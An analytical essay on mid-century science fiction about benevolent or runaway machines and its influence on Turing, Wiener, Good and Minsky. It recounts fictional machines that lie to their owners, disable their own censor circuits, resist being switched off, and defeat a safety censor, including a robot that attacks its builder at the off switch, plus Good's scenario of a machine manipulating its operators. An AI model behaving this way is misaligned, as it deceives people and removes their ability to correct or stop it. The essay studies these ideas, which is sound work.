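Asimov's First Law forbids robots to let a human come to harm through inaction. In "Little Lost Robot", which *Astounding* published four months before "With Folded Hands", this clause leads robots to rescue physicists who are in no real danger. Asimov was mainly interested in what might happen once the company removed the clause. Williamson imagined a manufacturer that kept a similar rule and built a much more powerful machine.

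Asimov's early robots don't take over towns, partly because each has its own brain and knows only what it can see or has learned. Asimov left unclear whether their First Law is weighed against the others. If it is, a firm order could also outweigh a faint danger. He wrote the First Law without exceptions, whereas a humanoid tells Underhill that it can't injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another". Calvin allowed the Machines a similar exception three years later.

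Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads the novelette as part of a conversation between science fiction writers, arguing that Williamson looked at Asimov's benevolent robots from a different angle rather than going back to hostile ones. This is plausible, since Williamson and Asimov wrote for the same magazine and the resemblance is close. But Williamson didn't mention Asimov's robots when he explained the story's origins, and he said he had written it without consulting Campbell.

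### The bomb and the crib

Williamson explained the story's origins to the literary critic Larry McCaffery in the mid-1980s, in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991). He had written it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb was starting to haunt people. It grew out of a feeling that technology developed "with the best intentions" might turn out disastrously in the long run. A more specific source was his unfinished story about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand heat, cold and radiation that would kill a man. Rereading it, he was struck by how inferior people are to machines in many ways. He wrote in his notes that the perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive.

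Both sources appear in the novelette. Sledge's career parallels the history of the bomb, from a harmless-looking paper on the atomic nucleus to ruined continents. The humanoid that stops Underhill's car lists its advantages over him, starting with being metal and plastic while he is mostly water. Sledge builds the humanoids to make up for the weapon, and this attempt causes a second disaster.

Williamson also connected the story to his early childhood. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico, in a house with a mud floor and curtains instead of doors. His mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions, bears and kidnappers. His father built a crib, and she apparently kept him in it long after he needed to get out and crawl. He called it "a psychological prison" and said it had left him with a deep distrust of benevolent protection. He couldn't hate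 the people protecting him, because he loved them.

This is weaker evidence than the notes and the unfinished story. Williamson said he saw the connection only when he looked back much later, and few people remember being two. He had also spent two years in psychoanalysis before he wrote the novelette, so he was used to looking for explanations in childhood. McCaffery was the first to suggest that the story might be about a child rebelling against its mother's protection. Williamson may well have been right about the crib, but he was interpreting his story rather than remembering how he wrote it.

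### What kind of story it is

Readers have taken "With Folded Hands" as a story about a misspecified goal, a satire on salesmanship and comfort, or an attack on overprotection.

The case for reading the Prime Directive as a misspecified goal comes mainly from Sledge, who says that it was his own idea, that he didn't know what it would lead to, and that he "had never meant it to be applied so thoroughly". This reading doesn't fit perfectly, because the humanoids don't carry out the whole instruction. They guard people very thoroughly but obey them less and less. Sledge's mistake also went beyond the directive's wording. If he had not made the Central impossible to change, he could have discovered the problem and fixed it.

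The satire is strongest in the first half. Underhill reassures himself with a line from his own sales manual, which claims that androids are big because the makers refuse to sacrifice power. He sighs with envy over the humanoids' booklet. The humanoids offer a free trial, charge no deposit, and keep every promise in the pictures. Williamson is less sharp about the customers. In the story, women choose 86 per cent of all household robots and fall for the booklet at once, a joke that has dated badly. A satire on comfort also needs people who are seduced by it, but Aurora is miserable by the time she loses her sweets, and nobody else in Two Rivers goes soft either, since they are bored, frightened or operated on.

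Overprotection explains more of the story, including the plastic blocks, the ban on sad novels and the humanoids' constant kindness. Underhill objects that "You can smother men with too much care". Williamson made much the same point in the 1983 interview *Wonder's Child*, telling Tibbetts that the humanoids were a sort of metaphor for society, which is driven by technology and limits the individual more and more. Tangent Online's *Classic Jack Williamson Interview* likewise describes the theme as freedom against social control. The Libertarian Futurist Society, which published Stoddard's essay, gave the novelette an award in 2018.

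Williamson, however, spent several pages on the details of the Central, which wouldn't matter much if the humanoids stood only for an interfering government. Unlike the people in a government, the Central can't change its mind, lose an election or get tired of enforcing a silly rule. This difference makes the novelette more than a complaint about officials and is the story's closest link to AI-risk concerns. A reader can accept that Williamson was thinking about his mother's crib and still learn something from Sledge's mistakes.

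According to Schlock Value, the genius of the story is that the robots are extremely helpful and not evil at all. This is true of the first half, but by the end they have removed Sledge's memories and lied about it, which is hard to call helpful. They are still not cruel, and all they gain from the operation is the chance to go on serving people.

### The sequel and its ending

Campbell liked the novelette and wanted a sequel. Williamson wrote "...And Searching Mind", which ran in *Astounding* from March to May 1948 and became the novel *The Humanoids* in 1949. Its hero, Clay Forester, is a scientist who runs a secret weapons laboratory on another planet, and he lives under heavy protection even before the humanoids arrive. Armed guards watch the laboratory from four towers, and Forester feels like a convict back from parole when he signs himself in.

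The humanoids land and take control of Forester's world, as they have of many others. When his wife, Ruth, complains that she is bored, they give her a drug called euphoride, which wipes out much of her memory and leaves her contented. Forester joins a small group of rebels who have mental powers that the humanoids lack. One can read minds, another can move objects by thought, and a little girl can teleport.

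The mental powers were Campbell's idea. He had become interested in Joseph Rhine's experiments on telepathy and similar claims at Duke University, and suggested that Williamson look into them. Williamson told McCaffery that he read a couple of Rhine's books and was halfway persuaded for a few days. Sledge couldn't stop the humanoids because he had designed them too well, and Campbell's odd solution was to give people a weapon that no designer could have foreseen. This allows the plot to continue, but it doesn't show where the argument from protection to control goes wrong.

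Williamson wasn't convinced either. He began the novel partly believing that nobody could destroy perfect machines. He planned to have the humanoids learn the mental powers themselves and use them to brainwash everyone completely. The ending would be a tragedy told from the point of view of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy.

The published ending is much harder to interpret. Forester stops hating the humanoids, and readers disagree about why. One reviewer on Worlds Without End can't decide whether Forester has realized that his hatred was a delusion or the humanoids have brainwashed him. Another reviewer there thinks the ambiguity is partly deliberate and partly due to confusion about the political message. Kirkus Reviews finds the novel more hopeful than the novelette. When McCaffery asked his question about Campbell, he assumed that the mental powers defeat the robots.

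Williamson remembered about fifty newspaper reviews, no two of which read the ending the same way. In 1983 he told Tibbetts that ambiguity was not really a bad thing, but that he had made the same point more effectively in the novelette. He told McCaffery that the ending was unsatisfactory and that he had tried to work out an alternative in another sequel, *The Humanoid Touch* (1980).

The disagreement bears on whether the humanoids have succeeded. If their job is to make people feel content, they do it very well. Sledge had spent fifty years as a hungry refugee who blamed himself for the ruin of a planet. After the operation, his guilt, fear and headache are gone, and he calls the humanoids "pretty wonderful".

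Sledge's approval is poor evidence, though, because the surgeons produced it. They could have made him approve of anything, including the war that destroyed Wing IV. Treatment for depression also changes how people see their lives, and most of us count that as a cure, but a patient normally asks for the treatment, knows roughly what it will do, and can complain afterwards. Sledge did agree to accept the humanoids' service, but he was close to death at the time, and nobody told him that he would lose his life's memories.

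The humanoids were not truthful later either. The one at the hospital claims that a tumour made Sledge imagine he had invented them, but the night before, in front of Underhill, a humanoid had told Sledge that its senses were now keener "than you made them". The tumour was a lie, presumably told to keep Underhill content. A machine whose job is to keep people content has no particular reason to be honest with them.

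Contentment also becomes hard to measure once the humanoids start operating on people who lack it. Underhill says he is perfectly happy because he is terrified of what will happen if he isn't. Any sensible person in Two Rivers would say the same, so the humanoids can't learn much by asking. They could watch for trembling hands, as the one in the car does, but that would give people a reason to learn to hold them still.

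Forester's change of heart is harder to judge than Underhill's, because he appears to mean it. He would sincerely believe he had been wrong about the humanoids whether they had brainwashed him or he had recognized a real mistake. Neither asking him nor reading his thoughts would show which had happened. That would require finding out what the humanoids had done to him before he changed his mind.

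## Machines that learn, answer any question or replace workers

Sledge built the Prime Directive into the Central and made sure that nobody, including himself, could change it. Asimov's engineers also fix the Laws at the factory, and the Games Machine works under the same three directives for three hundred years. Campbell, Robert Sheckley and Philip K. Dick wrote about machines that keep changing, either by designing their successors or by reinterpreting their purpose. Murray Leinster and Kurt Vonnegut described machines that cause trouble by giving people what they ask for.

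### Three generations in two days

*The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), published five years before Campbell took over *Astounding*, describes machines that save the solar system by building better machines. By the 26th century, machines do all the work, and the human population has shrunk from nearly ten billion to two million, most of whom play games. Aliens called the Outsiders attack with beams that kill every living thing but leave machines unharmed. The machines destroy the first hundred ships, but nearly ten thousand more are on their way.

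The machines pool their knowledge in a new brain, F-1, which they finish in a day. Roal, a human scientist, has a hunch about why the proton and electron in a hydrogen atom never collide, and F-1 uses it to work out how to get energy by annihilating matter. F-1 builds a smaller machine, F-2, to use this energy, and burns out its own generators in the process. F-2 decides that F-1 isn't worth repairing and dissolves it. F-2 then designs weapons and finally a sphere of pure force, which sends the Outsiders home. By then the Outsiders have killed everyone except Roal and his colleague Trest.

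This resembles I. J. Good's later idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which a machine able to design better machines would set off rapid, repeated improvement. Variety SF's *John W Campbell, Jr's "The Last Evolution" (short story, singularity, free)* (2009) makes the connection by including "singularity", a more recent word for much the same thing, in its title.

In an intelligence explosion, improvement continues on its own because each machine is better at designing machines than the one before. Campbell's machines, by contrast, redesign themselves because someone is attacking them. They had been thinking independently for decades without making such drastic changes. They also rely on Roal for ideas, so they can't improve much faster than people can supply hints. F-2 tells him, "Your swift brains have leapt ahead of us", and goes off to build what he has hinted at.

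The pace is still very fast, with F-1, F-2 and the sphere all appearing within about two days. If the first new machine took a day to design and each later one took half as long as the one before, there could in theory be any number of generations within two days, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never adds up to more than two. Campbell's machines get through three, and the steps don't keep getting shorter. F-2 appears within minutes, but the sphere takes about another day because F-2 first has to build a power plant nearly five hundred feet high. The improvement then apparently stops, since F-2, who narrates the story 125,000 years later, mentions nothing better than the beings of force.

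Humanity dies out in Campbell's story, but the machines are not to blame. They fight to save people, and their best design comes too late. Roal hardly seems to mind, since he considers man a parasite who would have held the machines back. Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* describes the plot accurately, because the machines outlive people without overthrowing them.

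Campbell passes quickly over the event that looks most like a modern AI-risk concern. The first being of force that F-2 makes, a sphere, tells F-2, "You, of matter, are inefficient", and fires at it. F-2 survives by turning the power plant's much stronger beam on the sphere. The next sphere is friendly, but Campbell never explains what F-2 did differently. Like a human designer, a machine that builds something cleverer than itself has to get the new machine's goals right before that machine is strong enough to resist correction.

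### A computer that answers everyone

*A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946) places the danger in an ordinary family's flat. Every home has a "logic", which is a screen with keys. Each logic is connected to a "tank", a building full of recorded facts and broadcasts, and the tanks are connected to one another across the country. People use their logics to make calls, check the weather and do their children's homework. The narrator repairs logics for a living.

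The safeguard is a set of censor circuits, which are supposed to answer forbidden questions with the message "Public Policy Forbids This Service." But a manufacturing fault too small for any gauge to detect has given one logic, Joe, a kind of ambition. The narrator insists that Joe isn't vicious and says, "He wants to work right." Joe explores the tank by remote control, finds that the censor circuits get in the way of good service, and blocks them all. Every logic in town then displays an invitation to ask how to do anything.

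One of the narrator's colleagues jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife. The logic asks whether she is blonde or brunette, then recommends soup coloured with green shoe polish, which contains a poison that kills only blonde women. A fourteen-year-old gets plans for a counterfeiting machine. Within a day, there are 54 more robberies than usual, all well planned. Logics also disclose the neighbours' ages, marriages and arrests to anyone who asks. The same service gives a drunk a harmless way to sober up, which makes him a fortune, and solves a vacuum tube problem that researchers had worked on for thirty years.

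The censor circuits fail because a logic can reach them. Logics fetch information by closing relays in the tank, and Joe uses that ability to switch off the restrictions on himself and every other logic, which the designers presumably had not expected.

A better-protected censor might also have failed, because the logics can combine facts. According to the message on the screen, no human experiment had revealed the shoe-polish poison, so the tank held no recipe to remove. Technicians try to cut off the records about explosives and murder, but harmless facts can become dangerous when combined. A thousand facts make 499,500 possible pairs, and nobody could check them all.

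When the narrator tells a technician to shut down the tank, the man replies that this would mean going back to "a kind of civilization we have forgotten how to run". The inhabitants of Forster's Machine were also dependent on it, but Leinster gives his characters an easy solution. The narrator works out that a faulty logic must be responsible and asks a coin-operated one in a restaurant where to find it. Logics can't lie, so it gives him the address. He replaces the faulty logic, Joe, with an ordinary one and keeps Joe in his cellar. He is sometimes tempted to turn Joe on again and ask how to avoid growing old.

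The Computer History Museum credits Leinster with seeing further ahead than most writers, though it discusses the story among science fiction's "lucky guesses". Leinster was also careful to show that the murders and robberies come from the people who ask Joe questions. Joe's goal is to answer them well, and he means nobody any harm.

### How ploughing became murder

The machines in Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird*, published in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in February 1953, have a narrower job. Watchbirds fly over the population and stun would-be murderers before they can strike. Most murderers give off unusual brain waves and glandular secretions when they are about to kill, and a watchbird can detect these from the air. But some don't, so detecting these signs would stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders. To prevent the rest, the manufacturers add learning circuits. Each bird picks up new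 facts about murder as it works and sends them to all the others.

Macintyre, an engineer, explains the five conditions in the circuits to his employer, Gelsen, and calls them foolproof:

1. The watchbird's purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
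3. Most murderers show certain chemical and electrical changes.
4. Some murderers don't show them.
5. The watchbird can detect those murderers by using data that fit the definition of murder.

At first the birds work very well, and violent crime falls by half, then by half again. The table lists the main cases in the order they appear in the story.

| Act that a watchbird stops | Supposed victim | Why it counts as murder |
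|---|---|---|
| A frightened thief aims at a grocer | The grocer | The thief shows the usual signs |
| A hired killer calmly takes aim | His target | The birds have learned to do without the signs |
| A man slaughters an animal | The animal | The definition covers all living organisms |
| Prison staff prepare an execution | The prisoner | It has no exception for lawful killing |
| A farmer whips his horse | The horse | It includes maltreatment |
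| An old man swats a fly | The fly | It sets no minimum size |
| An engineer switches off a watchbird | The watchbird | The birds now consider themselves alive |
| A surgeon makes an incision | The patient | It ignores the purpose of the cut |
| A driver turns off his engine | The car | It runs and is made of metal, like a watchbird |
| A farmer ploughs a field | The Earth | The birds now consider the planet alive |

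Most of these acts fit Macintyre's original definition. A cow is a living organism, and a slaughterman stops its functions. The definition was always too broad, but this did no harm while the birds relied on brain waves, because a slaughterman doing routine work doesn't give off those of a murderer. The harm begins with the fifth condition, which lets the birds use the definition itself to find culprits. The University of Sydney's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* (2026) attributes the catastrophe to learning combined with "absolute literal-mindedness", which summarizes this stage well.

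The birds widen the definition further when people try to turn them off. They have no central control, so engineers have to wait for each bird to come in for its weekly check. One company shuts down about a quarter of its birds, and the other birds register the loss. Nobody has told them that they aren't alive, so they conclude that they are, and they stop coming back. Asimov's Machines protect themselves because humanity needs them, whereas the watchbirds do so because they now count themselves as possible victims. Since they have decided that a moving metal object can be alive, they go on to protect cars, and soon radios too.

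The birds also begin to kill more readily because of a counting mistake. They are allowed to kill a murderer if all other means fail, and their records show that murders have soared since they began work. Suppose a town has 10 attempted murders a week and the birds prevent 9, so 1 person dies. They then start counting fly-swatting as murder, and prevent 100 of the town's 1,000 attempts. Their count of successful murders rises from 1 to 900, although no more people are dying than before. The birds would conclude that mild shocks don't work.

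The birds never count starvation, because it results from inaction. Cattle starve in their pens, farmers can't harvest, and famine begins. A clause about inaction like Asimov's would have made the birds count starvation, though after Two Rivers it is hard to be confident that this would have helped.

Macintyre's first remedy is a restricting circuit that would let the birds distinguish murder from things that only look like it. Gelsen objects that their makers would first have to know what murder is and why it happens, and "if we knew that, we wouldn't need the watchbirds". He is too pessimistic, because a short list of exceptions for animals, surgeons and lawful executions would have prevented much of the trouble, even if it left some hard cases. But soon after Macintyre suggests the circuit, the birds stop coming in for their weekly checks, so nobody can fit it.

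The manufacturers then build Hawks, faster and better-armoured machines that hunt watchbirds. The Hawks also have learning circuits, but no restricting circuits, because the manufacturers are in a hurry. Gelsen proposes waiting six months to a year for the watchbirds to wear out. The government representative calls this ridiculous and tells him that refusing to cooperate would be treason. Waiting is not a good plan either, since a year without harvests would kill a great many people. The Hawks shoot down 72 watchbirds one day and 50 the next. In the last lines, a Hawk that has hunted only metal organisms discovers that there are other kinds of organism.

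### Weapons that ignore the off switch

In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), the Soviet Union has nearly beaten the United Nations forces in a war, until underground factories begin making claws, small robots with spinning blades that are meant to kill from the start. Technicians on the Moon improve the designs. The claws are so dangerous that people keep well away from the factories, which eventually start to design new types themselves.

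United Nations soldiers wear radiation tabs that disable any claw that comes close. The claws have no rule against killing these soldiers, and they attack a man who loses his tab, whatever his uniform. The soldiers' protection therefore depends on a device outside the machine, and the newer types of claw have lead linings that defeat it. Dick doesn't say whether the factories added the linings to defeat the tabs or, perhaps, to protect the claws on a radioactive battlefield. Either way, the linings made the claws better killers, which is what people had built the factories to produce.

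The new types look human. One is a wounded soldier on a crutch, and another is a small boy, David, who carries a teddy bear and asks to come along. Soldiers take them into their bunkers, and the machines then let in hundreds more. Metal plates from the wreckage identify these types as the First and Third Varieties, so the survivors start looking for the Second among themselves. Klaus, a soldier in the Soviet army, shoots his comrade Rudi, who turns out to be human. A woman called Tasso then shoots Klaus, revealing that he is a machine. Major Hendricks, an American officer, assumes the search is over and gives Tasso his escape rocket and the signals for the secret base on the Moon. Then he finds the plate inside Klaus, which identifies him as the Fourth Variety, and learns that Tasso is also a machine when he sees several more Tassos walking towards him.

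Hendricks inferred from a gap in the numbering that exactly one type was missing. That inference would have been safe if people still drew up the list, but the factories could add types without notifying anyone.

As the Tassos reach him, he remembers the bomb that Tasso had used against the other varieties, and realises that one of the factories must have designed it for that purpose. He takes some comfort that the machines are already arming against each other. Butler had suggested that watches might drive clocks to extinction by being more useful to people. Dick's varieties have a less clear reason to fight, since their job is to hunt human beings and none of them needs the others out of the way. The ending works better as irony about people, who had justified the claws by saying that the Russians would have invented them otherwise.

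### Nothing wrong with the machines

Vonnegut (1952) said in his foreword to *Player piano* that the novel was mostly about managers and engineers. He had worked as a publicist for General Electric, and Splice Today's *A Social Satire in 1952* (2025) traces the book to what he saw at the company's plant in Schenectady, New York. In the novel, automatic factories make almost everything in America after a third world war. Paul Proteus manages one of them, the Ilium Works.

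According to LitCharts' guide to *Player Piano*, everyone in the novel takes a test to decide which field they should enter and whether they are intelligent enough for college. Most who pass become managers and engineers. The rest must join the army or a public works organisation, the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps. In Ilium they live across the river from the managers, and the two groups rarely mix. Van Vogt's Games Machine also sorts people by examination, but it hopes that everyone will eventually pass. Vonnegut's managers do not hope for this, and they would have no jobs to offer if everyone did pass.

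Vonnegut shows how a machine replaces a worker. Years before the story begins, Proteus and two colleagues recorded the hand movements of Rudy Hertz, an expert machinist, on a tape that now runs a whole group of lathes. Hertz was proud to be chosen. The tape works perfectly, and the factory no longer needs him or the other machinists. A player piano similarly reproduces music without a performer, its keys moving as if an invisible pianist were playing.

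The machines in Vonnegut's *Player Piano* do not misread orders or resist correction, and the people they replace still have homes and enough to eat. In Two Rivers, the humanoids ruin Underhill's business before they forbid anything, but then take away almost every other activity. Vonnegut's characters are unhappy because nobody needs them, although they may do as they like in their free time. EBSCO's *Player Piano by Kurt Vonnegut* emphasises this link between employment and self-worth.

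Vonnegut doubts that people might learn to live without jobs, as rich people often have, partly because the society he depicts still judges people by their work. But he doesn't present smashing the machines as a solution either. Proteus ends up leading a revolution, which fails. Amid the wreckage, some of the rebels cheerfully repair a broken drinks machine because they enjoy being good at something.

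The harm in the novel is at the edge of AI-risk concerns because it doesn't come from any goal of the machines. Like Domin in *R.U.R.*, the managers wanted to produce plenty of goods with very little labour, and they succeeded.

### The closest match to systems trained on data

Engineers train a present-day AI system on an enormous number of examples instead of writing out its rules the way Asimov's company writes out the Laws. They adjust the numbers inside the system until its output fits the examples well. Nobody can then simply look at those numbers and see what the system has learned.

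The watchbirds are the closest to current AI in how they go wrong, because they apply a concept to cases that their makers never considered and learn from each one. Joe looks the most familiar, since people now type questions to chatbots at home and developers try to block some of the answers. But he became dangerous through a manufacturing accident, and he works from facts that people have filed in the tank.

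Chatbots' refusals are a current example. Developers train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests partly by giving it examples of what to refuse and what to answer, and it must generalize to new requests. Some chatbots have refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, which only means stopping a program, because the pattern they had learned overlapped with danger but also included harmless uses of violent words.

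Unlike chatbots, the watchbirds start from written conditions and learn without supervision while they work. Developers do most of a chatbot's training before releasing it and can retrain it when they find a mistake. A watchbird only becomes stricter, whereas chatbots err in both directions. A chatbot that refuses a programmer's innocent question may still answer a dangerous one if somebody words it differently.

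## What computer scientists took from these stories, 1950 to 1993

The watchbirds in Sheckley's "Watchbird" go wrong in much the same way as some present-day AI systems, but the similarity is not evidence that anyone who builds such systems has read the story. People can reach the same idea independently, or get it from a colleague, a fairy tale or a machine they saw behave unexpectedly. The claim that AI-risk concerns came from science fiction requires evidence that the scientists knew the stories and that the stories influenced their thinking.

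### Three grades of evidence

If a scientist cites a story, he must have known it by the time he wrote. But he may already have had the idea and picked a story that his readers would recognise, as an engineer might mention Icarus in a lecture on aircraft safety.

Sometimes a scientist, or someone who knew him, reports that a story influenced him. Such reports are direct evidence of influence, but they usually rely on decades-old memories, and people tend to give a favourite author too much credit when a reporter asks.

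Often the story merely came first. In that case somebody could have borrowed the idea, but nothing shows that anybody did.

Shared details can strengthen a case for influence, whatever its grade. A scientist who repeats an unusual plot detail from a story is more likely to have borrowed from it than one who shares only its general theme, just as a teacher suspects copying when two pupils make the same odd mistake.

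### Turing and Butler

In 1951 Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. He predicted that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Butler mentions in *Erewhon*.

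Turing cites Butler in the sentence predicting that machines will take control, but he borrows only the outcome. Butler's machines improve slowly, as people keep choosing the more useful ones, whereas Turing expected machines to improve quickly through learning and conversation. He had spent years designing computers and thinking about how one might learn, so he had his own reasons for the prediction, and *Erewhon* gave his listeners a familiar picture of the outcome. He may also have meant the remark partly as a joke, since he had just been discussing intellectuals who would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs.

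### Wiener and the literal-minded wish

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he also started from Butler. He complained that people dismissed Butler's predictions because they assumed a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. His counterexample was an IBM checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its strategy based on past games. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the man who had written it.

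Wiener argued that a learning machine may find strategies that its programmer doesn't understand. It also works much faster than people, so they may not know to switch it off until it is too late. If they can't intervene in time, the outcome depends on the goal they gave it. He imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, since it couldn't practice in real ones. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. In a milder example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he can't sell all the bottles.

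Wiener then turned to stories about magic. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy sets a broom to fetch water and can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards his son dies in the machinery at work, and the company sends £200 as consolation. Wiener expected similar results whenever people work with machines and don't fully explain their purpose. If they can't interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

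This describes a misspecified goal more exactly than anything the characters in "With Folded Hands" say. But Wiener names no magazine story in the article, and he didn't need one, because Jacobs had published a clear example before Williamson was born.

It is harder to say whether Jacobs's story of the talisman influenced Wiener's thinking. His argument would work with only the checkers program and the war game as examples. But Wiener took such tales seriously. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he retells them at length and describes legends, myths and literature as a store of humanity's common sense. He writes that magic gives you "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He may well have seen the danger in the machines because he already knew it from the stories, but he doesn't say so.

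Wiener also mentions *R.U.R.* in the book, using Čapek's robots as an example of what people he calls gadget worshippers want to buy, rather than for their uprising. These people are impatient with human subordinates and would prefer something efficient that never answers back.

Wiener could easily have known the magazine stories too. He taught at MIT when Campbell was a student there, the two men knew each other, and in the early 1950s Wiener published a little science fiction under the name W. Norbert. Knowing Campbell doesn't show that Wiener took anything from Campbell's authors, and if anything it makes his choice of older stories more striking. He was writing for readers of *Science*, and he may have thought that Goethe and the *Arabian Nights* would impress them more than *Astounding*.

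### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician, had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at IBM about perceptrons, early machines meant to learn to recognise shapes. Near the end of the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he suggested that once people had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, ending in either Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

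Sledge gave the humanoids in "With Folded Hands" almost exactly this aim, but Good shows no sign of knowing how the story turned out. He cites only scientific work.

Good also worried about the speed of the change. He expected an artificial brain to be of little use until it was nearly good enough to start the explosion, so people would go from having no very good machines to having a great many in a short time. He favoured research on imitating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

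He developed the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, credit this paper with the first statement of the idea, although the IBM lecture already contains it. The later version runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being.
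2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth needs a further assumption about how much better each new machine is. Suppose that every machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself. The newest machine is then about 2.6 times as capable as the first after ten generations, and about 117 times after fifty. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the gain is 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and keeps halving, no machine in the series is ever more than 22 per cent better than the first. Good says that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he doesn't explain why the gains would not shrink.

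I. J. Good writes that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He finds it curious that this point is so seldom made outside science fiction, and adds, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

This acknowledgement is generous but vague, since Good gives no titles and describes only one story, in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. He treats the plot as an objection to his argument and answers that the machine could keep its job and gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" would have suited his purpose better, since its machines do design their successors, but nothing in the paper shows that he had read it.

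Good also does not say that science fiction gave him the idea. Scientists had come close to it without drawing on the magazines. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about the danger from AI, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1948 and 1949. Von Neumann suggested that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, but that above that level the process can become "explosive", with each machine building a more complex one. Good cited other work by von Neumann in 1959. He also knew Turing, who had been discussing machine intelligence with colleagues since the war.

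If science fiction writers influenced Good, it may have been by making the idea seem worth discussing. He complains that B. V. Bowden, a computer expert, had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replies that a machine costing twice as much might be ultraintelligent. He takes an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and values such a machine at a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He insists that these questions are real and urgent and deserve attention outside science fiction, evidently expecting some readers to laugh.

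A 1970 paper by Good, which Muehlhauser also quotes, comes closer to one of Asimov's plots. Some people had suggested being ready to switch off the machine's power. Good objected that the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who didn't fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. In "The Evitable Conflict", Calvin thinks that the Machines remove their enemies in a similar way, by arranging for them to lose their positions. Asimov's story appeared twenty years earlier, but Good compares the machine to a politician in the quoted passage, and he could have taken the idea of convenient appointments from the news.

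### Minsky, from "Runaround" to a ruined laboratory

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, acknowledged a much clearer debt. He was fourteen when "Runaround" appeared, and he later said that after reading it he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. His account is first-hand, but he gave it long afterwards, as a friend of Asimov's. The story helped to make him curious about thinking machines rather than afraid of them.

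Minsky wrote about the dangers in 1984, in an afterword to *True Names*, Vernor Vinge's short novel about people who meet in a simulated world inside a computer network. The web version, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (Minsky, 1984), has a note saying that he revised it considerably. A file from MIT, which he called the "Society of Mind" version, has repeated paragraphs and looks like a working draft. Both include the passage about "With Folded Hands", in slightly different words, so he probably didn't add it in the revision.

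Minsky expected people to stop writing detailed programs and simply tell computers what they wanted, and he saw three risks in this. The more freedom a servant has to choose the means, the more easily it can misinterpret the goal, as in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw", two of the tales Wiener had used. People also deceive themselves into thinking that they have clear wishes and merely can't express them. The greatest risk would come from programs that made themselves more and more powerful. He wrote that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead such machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

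Minsky gives Williamson's robots as his first example of a machine whose goals seem benevolent. He also mentions the computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a character in *True Names* itself. The example doesn't fit "With Folded Hands" perfectly, because Sledge was careful, and his own precautions stopped him from correcting the humanoids. The story fits Minsky's second risk better, because Sledge was sure he knew what people needed.

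In 1984 Minsky was using the stories as illustrations. In 1992 he wrote fiction of his own, in two chapters that he and his co-author, the science fiction writer Harry Harrison, left out of their novel *The Turing Option*. In an introductory note, he says that they had wanted to show Asimov the drafts because the chapters dealt with the problems Asimov had explored, "namely, how to keep a robot (or person) from going insane", but Asimov was too ill.

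When Brian, who built the robot in the chapters, asks it to fetch a few sheets of paper, the robot, Robin, decides on 99, reasoning that four is close to five, five to six, and so on. Later it plays chess so slowly that part of its mind sets a new goal of letting nothing interfere with the game. When Brian reaches for the off switch, Robin slashes his arm. Brian's friend Ben suggests giving Robin Asimov's First Law, so Brian installs a censor that blocks any action likely to injure someone.

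The censor stops Robin from connecting a high-voltage line to the off switch. Robin then welds a metal plate over the switch. The censor no longer recognises the covered switch as dangerous, so Robin connects the line behind the plate. Brian makes the censor more intelligent, and it begins to look for hazards that might arise from negligence. By the next afternoon Robin has blunted the tools, punched holes in the plastic bags and cut up the electrical cables. It has also welded every hard object into a single lump so that nobody can use any of them as a club.

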